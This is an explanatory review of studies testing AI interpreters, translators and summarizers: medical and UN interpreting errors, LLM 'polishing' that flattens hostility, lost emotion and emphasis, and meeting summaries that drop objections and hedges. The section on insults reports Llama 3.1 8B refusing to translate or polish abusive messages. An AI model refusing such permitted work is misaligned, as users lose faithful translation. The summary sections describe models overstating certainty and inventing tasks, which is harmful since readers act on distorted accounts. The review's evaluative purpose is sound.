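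Names caused many of the errors. Greece became "Chris" and Haiti became "Heidy". When the delegate from Bangladesh ended with the national slogan "Joy Bangla", Wordly used it as the name of the meeting's chair and referred to the chair as a woman. Some less obvious errors were more dangerous. When a speaker said in Arabic that maternal deaths had fallen by about 70%, listeners in French and Russian heard that they had fallen to about 70%. Wordly also started late, sometimes by more than 32 seconds, and did not always interpret a speaker's last sentences.

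Wordly's scores for two speeches in Russian differed greatly depending on the speaker. Translating into English, it scored 71% for the Russian delegate and 16% for the Uzbek one, although both spoke at almost the same speed and the graders set the source language in advance for both. The Uzbek delegate had a heavier accent, used some acronyms and had to deal with an interruption from the chair.

Nobody graded a human interpreter on the same speeches. The team chose speeches with strong accents, figures, acronyms or fast delivery, and professionals would have lost some marks on these too. An interpreter who interpreted half the segments well and the other half poorly would score 75% and only just pass. Most of the graders were WHO language staff, whose work AI might replace, and they had already judged earlier AI interpreting at WHO inadequate. The 46% is therefore hard to compare with any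 human standard. The examples are more persuasive, because a professional who missed the name of a country would probably say "the delegate" instead of inventing a person.

### In the doctor's office

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 14 passages from recorded medical appointments in which doctors explained diagnoses and treatments. In early 2026, a researcher read each passage aloud, including the "ums", to Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone. Trained medical interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated all the results back into English, and a clinician judged whether each error mattered medically, without knowing whether the app or an interpreter had made it.

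The clinician found such errors in 33% of the app's passages and 5% of the interpreters'. One passage, for example, might say "cyst" where the doctor had said "sciatica". The March preprint of the study, *There’s not an APP for That* (2026), breaks the results down by language:

| Language | App: passages with a medically important error | Interpreter: passages with a medically important error |
|---|---|---|
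| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The study covered six languages, not the seven mentioned in the preprint's summary. The interpreters, described there as certified, had no national certification. They had completed four-week courses and worked locally. The app did almost as well as the interpreter in Amharic, but there seems to have been only one interpreter for each language, so this result may reflect that person's performance more than anything about Amharic.

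The setup had other weaknesses. After a trial on 20 passages, one researcher marked the app's errors and another marked the interpreters', and the clinician saw only the passages they had marked. A stricter researcher on one side would have widened the gap. Translating everything back into English could also have added or hidden errors.

The machine did much better in a second medical test. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, compared a translation app with certified interpreters in three scripted English–Spanish appointments with an ear, nose and throat doctor. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings out of 5 without being told which came from the app. Interpreters averaged 4.82 for conveying the meaning and the app 4.70. For medical terms, interpreters averaged 4.81 and the app 4.75.

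The researchers decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to 0.3 points, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The app met this standard for meaning, medical terms and completeness, but not for clarity or overall quality. With a stricter limit of 0.2 points, it met the standard only for medical terms. Most ratings were at or near the maximum, which makes differences hard to detect, and the clinicians' ratings agreed only weakly with one another. The test was also not independent, because many of the researchers work at the university that developed the app.

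The choice of language explains some of the disagreement between the two studies. Spanish was also one of the app's best languages in the test by Feinberg and colleagues. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025) tested written instructions for patients leaving hospital, so its results show the effect of language without any speech recognition. In Spanish, 7% of sections had medically important errors whether AI or a professional had translated them. In Somali, AI made such errors in 92% of sections and professionals in 13%. A hospital that tested a system only in Spanish would therefore learn very little about how well it works in Somali.

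### Why the results conflict

In these tests, machines range from better than most professionals to unfit for use. Some of that range comes from the material, but whether a speech was prepared explains only part of it. Wordly did badly on the World Health Assembly speeches, which were also formal statements. An older test contradicts Ding's pattern. According to Ding, Fantinuoli and Prandi found in 2021 that machines came close to interpreters in how much information they conveyed, mostly in impromptu speeches. That test used only five two-minute extracts, with one interpreter for each.

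Sunak's speech may have been easy for machines because it had a single speaker, a standard accent, complete sentences and few technical terms. The fleet manager's call to the garage could easily differ in all four respects.

Some comparisons also replace the machine interpreter with a text translator, which has an easier job. Ioannidis gave DeepL the transcript of a finished speech, so it had each full sentence before translating it. Only 2 of its 28 errors came from speech recognition, whereas recognition caused most of the major errors on Ding's prepared speech. *A corpus based analysis of semantic similarity* (2026) compared text translators with simultaneous interpreters between Chinese and English. It found that the machine translations conveyed enough of the meaning but were weaker than the interpreters' on nuance and unstated links between ideas. These results show how well the translation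 step can work under good conditions, and a live product will usually do worse.

The Warsaw event took place in June 2025 and Ding's test eight months later, but the two used different languages and products, so the better scores in Ding's test don't measure progress. Both came before the translation models that OpenAI and Google released in May and June 2026. Those models may well have narrowed the gap with interpreters on spontaneous speech, but showing that would take a new test in which interpreters work on the same recordings of unscripted conversation.

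Graders also differ in what they count as an error. The accredited interpreters in Warsaw made about 5 errors per 1,000 words, while Ioannidis counted about 23 per 1,000 in the official interpretation at the European Parliament. Both events used interpreters qualified to work for European Union institutions, so most of this difference probably comes from the counting and the difficulty of the speeches, not the interpreters' ability. As with the studies of medical interpreters, comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

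Companies that study their own systems often do not compare them with interpreters. Boostlingo, which sells interpreting services and software, tested two of its systems on real and staged medical conversations with background noise and interruptions. According to MultiLingual's *Boostlingo’s New Study Helps Define How AI Interpreting Should Be Measured*, both beat an open-source model and a commercial rival on three automatic metrics. Boostlingo chose the competitors itself. Experts supplied reference translations, but the study did not test interpreters under the same conditions. The results might help a hospital choose between those systems, but they do not show whether any of them is as good as an interpreter. Boostlingo published examples of its systems' failures and says it is not claiming to have solved medical interpreting.

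Claims of human-level interpreting need the same check. Ding describes a 2024 paper by Cheng and colleagues that reported human parity in interpreting largely unprepared speech between English and Chinese. The paper defined human level by a threshold from earlier research, and no interpreter worked on the same speeches. In July 2025 ByteDance announced an interpreting model with accuracy "close to human interpreters". Ding's test of five products seven months later included ByteDance's Doubao, which may use a model of this type. None of the five beat more than 10 of the 26 people on either part of the interview.

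## Tests of tone, politeness and emotion

An AI mediator can keep every fact in a message and still hide how angry the speaker is. Human interpreters do this too, as when they toned down the attacks in the European Parliament. Most error scores would barely reflect this, because they count changes of content. Some newer tests measure what the recipient can still tell about the speaker.

### What a reader can still infer

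Suppose a mildly annoyed customer and a furious one both write to a garage about their brakes. A writing assistant turns both messages into "Could you please take another look at the brakes?" The request is still right, but the garage can't tell which customer is about to leave. If the assistant had softened both messages by the same amount, the garage could still have seen which customer was angrier and learned to allow for the softening.

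Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, turned this idea into a test called MEZZO. They collected 33,841 English messages, such as tweets, online comments and requests. Human annotators had already rated them for qualities such as politeness, distress and toxicity, which here means how hostile or abusive a comment is. Four small language models then rewrote the messages on the instruction "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." A separate model acted as the reader, and estimated each quality from the original message and again from the polished one. The main measure is

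Retention = r(polished) / r(original)

where r is the correlation between the reader's estimates and the human ratings. For toxicity, r was 0.830 on the original messages. After Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, had polished them, r was 0.345. Retention was therefore 0.345/0.830, or 42%.

The table compares this model with Qwen3 14B, which edited much more lightly, and with a translation program that put each message into German and back into English. A figure above 100% means the reader did slightly better on the rewritten messages. Irony has only a yes-or-no rating, so its figure uses a related measure.

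| | Polished by Llama 3.1 8B | Polished by Qwen3 14B | Translated into German and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text changed | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Toxicity retained | 42% | 94% | 92% |
| Politeness retained | 67% | 97% | 89% |
| Distress retained | 86% | 101% | 98% |
| Strength of emotion retained | 93% | 98% | 93% |
| Empathy retained | 95% | 105% | 100% |
| Irony retained | 101% | 101% | 97% |

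Retention doesn't show where on the scale the loss occurs, so Chen and Chen plotted the reader's average estimate after polishing against its average estimate before. If polishing left toxicity unchanged, the line would have a slope of 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.59 among the milder comments and 0.06 among the more toxic ones, so only about 6% of the difference between a hostile comment and a very hostile one remained. They compare this to an audio compressor, which turns down loud sounds more than quiet ones.

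In one pair of comments, the reader scored a mildly dismissive original 0.33 for toxicity and an openly hostile one 0.93. After polishing, they scored 0.04 and 0.01, so the hostile writer now seemed slightly friendlier than the dismissive one. Polishing had changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

Polishing also made messages more polite, by 0.70 standard deviations for the rudest fifth and 0.22 for the politest fifth. But it made messages read as more distressed, whatever their original level of distress. The increase was largest for the calmest writers, at 0.61 standard deviations. These shifts could make a calm customer seem upset and a furious one seem reasonable.

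A reader might learn to correct for this. Someone at the garage may know that when one customer writes "a little disappointed", she is livid. Chen and Chen tested how much could be learned by training a new reader model on polished messages. Training should recover the original ratings if polishing only shifts the whole scale, but it can't help if polishing turns different messages into nearly the same text. For toxicity under Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the correlation from 0.345 to 0.533, which recovered 39% of the loss. For politeness it recovered 54%. These figures are for one kind of model trained on at most 4,000 examples, and a different or larger model might have recovered more.

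A warning helped much less. When Chen and Chen told a language model that an AI assistant had polished the message and asked it to judge what the original writer felt, the model recovered only about 6% of the toxicity loss. A general label saying that AI has edited a message would probably not help the garage much.

The loss also affects the people who use the tool. In a simulation where half of the senders polished their messages with Llama 3.1 8B, a ranking by toxicity identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided, but 6% of those who polished their messages. If the garage used this ranking to call back its angriest customers first, it would miss most of those who used a writing assistant.

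### Courtesy or translation

Llama 3.1 8B deleted swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it, repeated punctuation from 84% and intensifiers from 65%. An editor tidying a message would cut the same things, but in an angry message they are much of the evidence that the writer is angry.

How much tone the models preserved depended heavily on the instruction. When Chen and Chen asked for a more professional message, Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of the toxicity signal and 42% of the politeness signal, while the more cautious Qwen3 14B kept 60% and 81%. When they asked only for corrections of grammar, spelling and punctuation, both models kept at least 98% of both signals. When they asked the models to keep the writer's exact tone and emotional intensity, Qwen3 14B did so by changing only about 2% of the text. Llama 3.1 8B still changed 37% and kept 64% of the toxicity signal.

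The German translation program, which had no instruction to improve the text, changed 21% of it and kept 92% of the toxicity signal. Qwen2.5 7B, which was asked to polish the text, changed 25% and kept 76%. For hostility, then, the kind of rewriting seems to matter as well as the amount. The two kept nearly the same share of the politeness signal, 89% and 90%, so translation lost some of that signal too. These results suggest that a model softens hostile messages when asked to make them presentable, and that plain translation mostly did not soften them in this test.

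These results don't establish that live translation is safe. The test covered only one closely related language and used an older kind of program that does nothing but translate. Many current products use general language models, which may make the wording more polite as they translate. Translating into German also requires a choice between the familiar "du" and the formal "Sie" when addressing the mechanic, but translating back into English hides that choice because both become "you". The messages were written, not spoken, and no person read the polished versions. Small open models did the polishing, and larger commercial models might soften messages more or less than these did.

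Some evidence about commercial models comes from essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. When the students revised their own drafts, the share of emotional words typically changed by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. This is consistent with Chen and Chen's test, in which calm messages came out more distressed. Judged only by the number of emotional words, the models would seem to add feeling, even where they make it harder to tell one writer's feelings from another's.

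Models sometimes changed a writer's meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the comparison, and dropped "perhaps" from the second, which made a tentative conclusion firm. It had also been given an expert's advice on improving the essay, which may have led it to change more than grammar. The researchers chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But a mediator that tidies a transcript makes the same kind of edit, and a summary always involves rewriting.

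In the same paper, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a language model. Those who let it write much of the text were considerably more likely to take neither side. They chose how much to rely on the model, so they may have held weaker opinions to begin with.

### Meaning, function and social fit

A translation can also get the tone wrong by using the wrong level of formality. Korean verb endings, for example, show how much respect the speaker is giving the listener, so a translator working from English has to choose a level that the English may not specify.

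Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested this with 5,624 translation tasks from film and television subtitles. They covered every direction between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each line, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions in three layers:

- Meaning covers facts, names, quantities and grammatical distinctions that affect the sense.
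- Function covers whether the line still does what the speaker intended, such as refusing or complaining, in a similar tone and in natural language.
- Social fit covers formality, respect and what the relationship between the speakers calls for.

If the fleet manager tells the garage, "I'm sick of asking," the translation should convey that she has asked before, still be a complaint, and address the mechanic as a customer would. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the translations, and the score is the share of questions answered yes.

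The ten systems tested ranged from Google Translate to language models available in spring 2026. All ten did best on meaning, worse on function and worst on social fit. The table groups similar questions and gives average pass rates across the systems.

| Translating into | Meaning | Function | Social fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 70% | 57% | 51% |
| Bengali | 85% | 72% | 68% |
| Indonesian | 84% | 75% | 66% |
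| Korean | 83% | 67% | 56% |

Standard metrics missed many of these failures. Haznitrama and Oh used CometKiwi, a quality estimation model, to score the translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system. In the quarter that CometKiwi rated highest, 10.7% of translations passed no more than 60% of their checklist, while 62% of those in the lowest-rated quarter passed at least 90%. Three other metrics gave similar results. A live warning based on such a score would miss some socially awkward translations and flag many good ones.

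In one case, an Indonesian speaker tells someone that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean version is accurate, and CometKiwi scored it in the top quarter, but it passed only 2 of 23 checklist questions because it sounded cold where the line needed warmth. The coldness is a real fault, but 21 failures for an accurate sentence suggest that many of the questions tested the same fault. Only about 18% of all the questions in the study concern meaning, so an accurate translation can score badly because of its tone.

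Telling the models about the situation helped. On about 1,090 difficult lines, seven language models passed an average of 36.4% of the questions when they were given only the languages, and 40.3% when they were also told the setting and the speakers' relationship. An instruction that spelled out purpose, audience and tone raised the average to 49.0%, and one that drew on notes about the two cultures raised it to 51.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, from 40.3% to 75.2%.

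Two details of the setup make these gains harder to interpret. The two simplest instructions told the models to translate literally and not to adapt tone or register, which left little room to use information about the speakers. The cultural notes also helped shape the checklists, which may have given models with those notes an advantage in the test. A live translator would probably still do better if told that one caller was a customer and the other a mechanic. Providing earlier turns of the conversation also helped one smaller model, but only by 1 to 2 points on the three language pairs where the gain was clear.

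The decline from meaning to social fit may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Eleven native speakers checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 75% of them. They saw only the translation, because Haznitrama and Oh couldn't find annotators fluent in both languages. They were more lenient than the judge, and adjusting the scores to match them added 12 to 19 points in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Most of the adjustment was to function and social fit. Haznitrama and Oh used small language models as the recipients who replied to each translation, so they never observed a person misunderstanding one.

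Under the instruction with the cultural notes, the models had to match the tone to the norms of the listener's culture and spell out important things the speaker had only implied. Matching the tone is good translation when choosing Korean verb endings. But if the fleet manager is rude on purpose, a translation that makes her respectful could gain points for social fit while softening what she said. The questions about function ought to catch this, since they cover whether the translation keeps the tone. The study can't show how often they would, because a filter removed material with swearing, insults and slurs, including 185 of the original 3,000 subtitle segments.

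### Emotion in a translated voice

Spoken translation has to convey emotion through the voice as well as the words. Cheng, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *STEB*, tested this on 32.6 hours of Chinese and English recordings from dramas, audiobooks, interviews and other sources. They compared six systems, including ByteDance's commercial live interpreter, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, but not Google's or OpenAI's live translation models.

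An automatic judge scored from 1 to 5 how well each translation preserved the speaker's emotion. One model described the translated voice in words, another condensed the description, and a language model compared the result with a description of the original speaker. A separate score covered non-verbal sounds such as laughter, crying and audible breathing. The table shows results for translation from Chinese into English and includes BLEU, a rough measure of how well each system translated the words.

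| System | Design | Emotion (of 5) | Non-verbal sounds (of 5) | BLEU (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Cascade | 1.68 | 2.31 | 41.6 |
| Three-stage | Cascade | 1.73 | 2.25 | 38.2 |
| UniSS | End-to-end | 3.61 | 1.31 | 28.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 | End-to-end | 3.57 | 1.58 | 30.8 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | End-to-end | 3.34 | 1.25 | 26.0 |
| SeamlessExpressive | End-to-end | 3.10 | 1.29 | 17.8 |

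The cascades translated the words best and conveyed emotion worst, and the same was true for translation from English into Chinese. A buyer choosing by translation quality alone would pick the system that makes an angry caller sound calm. To preserve the emotion, both cascades sent the speech synthesizer a written description of it along with the text. This made almost no difference, and the three-stage system scored 1.73 with or without the description. Both cascades used the same synthesizer, VoxCPM2, so a better one might narrow the gap. The end-to-end systems seem to make more use of the sound than the small models in Billa's experiments did.

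No system did well with non-verbal sounds. The cascades did somewhat better because they wrote each sound into the text as a marker, such as "[Laughter]", for the synthetic voice to reproduce. Losing these sounds can make a message harsher as well as milder. If the manager laughs as she says "You people are hopeless", a regular at the garage would take it as teasing, but the same words in a flat voice would be an insult.

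The judge's emotion scores correlated with listeners' scores at 0.52, and the listeners' scores correlated with one another at 0.58. That is good enough for comparing systems, but not for judging a single sentence. The researchers kept only recordings on which the listeners agreed reasonably well. When a model instead listened to both recordings and scored them directly, its correlation with listeners was close to zero. Dramas supplied the largest share of the recordings, and actors probably express anger more clearly than people on the phone do.

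Emphasis can change the message too. A manager who says "I didn't ask *you* to test the brakes" implies that she asked someone else. If she stresses "test" instead, she implies that she asked for something different, perhaps a replacement. *STRESSTRANSFER* (Chen, Song and Nakamura, 2025) tested whether systems could place the emphasis correctly in Chinese, using 218 short English recordings of sentences like this. In written translations, where systems marked the stressed word, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the emphasis right 68% of the time and GPT-4o 47%.

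Four people judged whether they could hear the right emphasis in the spoken translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a separate synthetic voice succeeded 45% of the time, the audio version of GPT-4o 41%, and the researchers' own system, trained specifically for emphasis, 46%. A language model had judged the written translations, so Gemini's drop from 68% in writing to 45% in speech may partly reflect the change of judge. The drop is still consistent with Gemini often identifying the right word and the synthetic voice failing to stress it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

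### Insults, threats and swearing

A translation model can change how offensive a remark is even when nobody has set a filter for swearing.

People probably fear most that a translation will add an insult the speaker never said. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) checked four translation models for this across 207 languages. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity before and after translation, and the researchers flagged translations that scored clearly higher than the original. They flagged at most 1.1% of translations into English and 0.07% of translations out of it. Some of those may be false alarms.

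The paper concludes that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source text. But the test sentences came from a collection that professionals had written to be inoffensive. The test can therefore show that the systems rarely add insults that weren't in the source, but not whether they preserve hostility when a speaker expresses it.

Some language models refuse to translate offensive text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some abusive posts into English. After the researchers trained the model further on translation examples, its refusal rate fell in all 17 languages they tested. People checked a sample of the original refusals and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. The refusals therefore seem to come from the model's general safety training and to be removable with further training, at least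 in a model of this size. The automatic refusal detector overcounted in some languages. In the Arabic sample, only 40% of the outputs it flagged were real refusals.

The same model refused to polish 7.5% of the messages in Chen and Chen's toxicity test, almost all of them at the hostile end, while the three Qwen models refused at most 0.1%. The 42% retention figure excludes these refusals. When Chen and Chen counted the refusal text as the message the reader received, retention fell to 31%. A live AI interpreter could also pass on a refusal as if it were the speaker's message. If the manager swears at the mechanic and the model answers "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the mechanic may hear this in a synthetic voice and take it for the manager's reply.

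A model can tone down text a great deal and still rarely refuse a request. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini paraphrase 23,347 English sentences, many containing slurs or obscenities. They asked for three versions of each and gave no instruction about tone. The model refused outright 232 times in 70,041 attempts, or about once in 300.

Ten linguists then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four classes: polite, informal, derogatory and taboo. They did not know which sentences were the originals. Only 16% of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and about half had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 38% were still derogatory and 59% had become informal or polite. In one example, a greeting that contained a homophobic slur became "Hello, individual". The polite sentences mostly stayed polite, so the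 changes were largely toward more polite language.

A test that counted only refusals would have rated this model almost perfectly faithful. Many listeners and online forum moderators might prefer the milder versions. But a mechanic who receives "Hello, individual" doesn't know that the customer used a slur, so he can't object to it, report it or decide to end the call over it. He may also not understand why colleagues who speak the customer's language are offended.

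These results may not apply to translation. Someone who asks for a paraphrase wants different words and may not mind if they are gentler. A translation model also has to find new words, but it is usually trained on examples of faithful translations. GPT-4o mini also dates from July 2024. Repeating the experiment with current live translators would require hostile speech as input and linguists who know both languages well enough to judge whether a translated insult is as strong as the original.

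## Tests and audits of conversation summaries

A summary has to leave out most of what people said, so an omission is a fault only if the reader would have decided differently after hearing the conversation itself.

### When an omission matters

Suppose a delivery company holds a short meeting about six vans that are in for repair. The manager asks whether all six can go out on Monday. The mechanic says that four are finished and the other two can go as long as their brake pads arrive by Friday. The safety officer disagrees, and wants someone to road-test those two before they make any deliveries. "Noted," the manager says. "Let's plan on Monday." An AI then sends this summary to the dispatcher, who assigns vans to drivers:

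"The meeting covered the return of six vans to service. Four are finished. The mechanic discussed brake pads for the other two. The manager is planning for all six to go out on Monday."

Every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out the mechanic's condition and the safety officer's objection, so the dispatcher assigns all six vans. If she had been in the meeting, she would have checked that the brake pads had arrived and asked about the road test.

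Lack of space doesn't excuse this, because a more useful summary is five words shorter: "The manager plans to send out all six vans on Monday. Two need brake pads by Friday, and the safety officer objects to using them without a road test." This version doesn't mention that four vans are finished, but the dispatcher can do her job without knowing that.

The company's accountant, who only wants to know that the repairs are nearly over, could use either version. For the dispatcher, the longer version is hidden editorializing, because it leaves out the objection and nobody asked for that. A summary can therefore be faithful enough for one reader and misleading for another, and the software often has no information about who will read it. Checking each claim against the transcript would give the longer version a perfect score, and a coverage score would reveal the problem only if the evaluator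 had listed the condition and the objection as points to include.

### Errors about meetings

Many meeting products also include an assistant that answers questions about what people said. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which sells one of these products, built an automatic search for questions that such assistants get wrong. Their system picks a kind of question, such as who raised an objection or what happened first, and a language model writes one that a participant might ask. The assistant answers from the transcript. A separate judge model scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness, and a score of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure. The system then asks more questions of the kinds that have caused failures.

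Across 20 transcripts of design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions, GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures, because the test searched for weak spots. In a trial on five of the transcripts, this search found failures in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% when the kinds of question were chosen at random.

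The table shows what went wrong in the 1,049 failures across the three models. The examples are invented and refer to the meeting about the vans.

| Failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident paraphrase of vague words | 27% | "The manager accepted the objection." |
| Unsupported count or claim of completeness | 17% | "The mechanic listed three remaining repairs." |
| Wrong speaker | 16% | "The mechanic asked for a road test." |
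| Decision made to sound final | 13% | "The team agreed to send out all six vans." |
| Invented or overly specific task | 10% | "The mechanic will collect the brake pads on Friday." |
| Wrong order of events | 9% | "The safety officer objected before anyone mentioned brake pads." |
| Wrong reason | 4% | "The safety officer objected because of the cost." |
| Unsupported list of participants | 3% | "The drivers joined the discussion." |

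Most of these errors begin with something someone actually said. "Noted" can mean the manager agrees or has heard enough, and the assistant picks one meaning. Such ambiguity may also be why informal meetings were harder. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about design meetings, where people change the subject quickly, compared with 3.4% of questions about parliamentary sessions, where people take turns.

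Invented tasks made up a larger share of failures for GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest model, than for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, because GPT-5.2-chat made far fewer errors of other kinds, such as naming the wrong speaker. The shares correspond to about 28 invented tasks for GPT-5.2-chat, 29 for GPT-4.1 and 52 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Some of the failures in the five-transcript trial were omissions. When Khairy and colleagues had the judge score only faithfulness, the failure rate fell from 7.1% to 5.2%, because the judge no longer counted answers that were correct but left out something critical. The judge also missed some errors. It caught 92% of those that the researchers planted in good answers, but only 79% of the planted errors that changed a number. The trial tested single answers, so AI could do better or worse on full summaries, where it must also choose the topics.

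Some attribution errors come from the transcript, where the recognizer has run two people's turns together. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) found that when several people discuss one topic, the summarizer may also describe their contributions too generally to show how they differ. For example, "The mechanic and the safety officer discussed the two remaining vans" names the right speakers but omits that they disagreed.

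*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that language models can compensate for certain mistakes in the words or speaker labels and still produce a useful summary. If a transcript attributes the safety officer's demand for a road test to the mechanic, the rest of the conversation may show who made it. But the model has to guess, and a wrong guess appears in the summary as fact.

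A summary can also connect the wrong pieces of real information, an error that *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, calls "wrong linking". Checking whether each item appears somewhere in the transcript would miss it. Every item in "Four vans need brake pads by Friday" came up in the meeting, but the sentence would lead the dispatcher to hold back the wrong vans.

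### Changes of framing

A summary can also change how positive or negative a conversation sounds. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarize 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labeled each interview and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how often the labels differed and the two most common changes.

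| Model | Any change | Neutral to negative | Negative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 7.3% | 13.1% |

The models made negative interviews neutral slightly more often than they made neutral ones negative, so softening alone doesn't explain the changes. Complete reversals between positive and negative were very rare.

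The rates may overstate the problem. A long interview with one alarming passage could fairly be labeled neutral, and a three-line summary of that passage negative, even if the summary is accurate. The labeling model also makes mistakes. Alessa and colleagues assumed from earlier psychological research that a change of framing would influence readers, but did not test this with readers. All four summarizing models are old and three are small, so current products need to be tested separately.

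The models also gave slightly more weight to how an interview began. Between 4% and 6% of summaries were clearly closer to the first third of the interview than to the middle third. This could be reasonable for broadcast interviews, where the presenter often introduces the main point. In the van meeting, the same weighting would favor the manager's question over the objection.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared models' summaries of written BBC news with summaries by people. One article covered a study that had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The human summary reported the finding, while a model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries fit the facts, but the model's framed the finding as a scandal. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed stories more than the human writers did,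 though about 53% of the human summaries of political news also contained some framing.

### From "may" to "is"

Rewriting a sentence can easily remove its expressions of doubt, because the sentence usually reads better without them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens in single sentences, where a model has little reason to cut anything. Five language models reworded scientific findings and sentences from chest X-ray reports. They also rewrote the findings as newspaper copy and the X-ray sentences in simple language for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each original with its rewrite and judged which sounded more certain.

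Plain rewording changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model, and in 24% to 38% of the X-ray sentences. Rewriting in newspaper style changed it more often, reaching 75% for two models. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a statement more certain as less certain. In one example, a report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating the disease too early.

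These percentages depend on a judgment on which people often disagree. When 129 people compared a sample of the sentence pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable judge, but many readers would consider some of the changes it flagged trivial. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people also inflate claims, with around 30% of human-written scientific findings stated more strongly as they pass through the media. Telling the models to preserve the original level of certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

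Summaries may be less faithful to conversation than to this written material. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarizing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, the informal expressions people use when they aren't sure. Formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent, though the effect varied with the type of summary. A summary is therefore more likely to drop the doubt from "I dunno, I sort of think it's the brakes" than from "It is possible that the brakes are at fault", even if both speakers are equally unsure.

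An evaluator can check for these losses directly. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty in its checklist for judging summaries, such as whether the summary drops words like "may" and "suggests" or presents speculation as established fact. In June 2026, Hongbo Du, Zixin Lu and Jiaming Qu released *Possible or Definite?*, a medical benchmark listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur. It tests whether language models preserve a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis when they summarize or revise a text.

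### Summaries of summaries

Meeting notes are often summarized again, for example in a weekly report. In the X-ray test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one rewording and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewording.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed messages through chains of 100 AI steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI. The researchers had marked 26 details in one of the messages, a 195-word article about a city council's decision to renovate three libraries. On average, about nine of those details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps.

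The name of the city survived in every chain, and the 6–3 vote survived in 30% of them. Hedges and claims, including a councilman's objection that the timeline was unrealistic, had a half-life of one step. With a half-life that short, doubts and objections are at risk even in a weekly report, although nobody forwards a meeting note through 100 AIs.

The models also tended to replace disagreement, such as "some people argue", with a framework of factors to consider. Another message described three views on how organizations should handle personal data, and on average fewer than one of the three remained at the end. In the van meeting, the safety officer's objection would become something like "safety is a key consideration", and nobody would have to respond to it.

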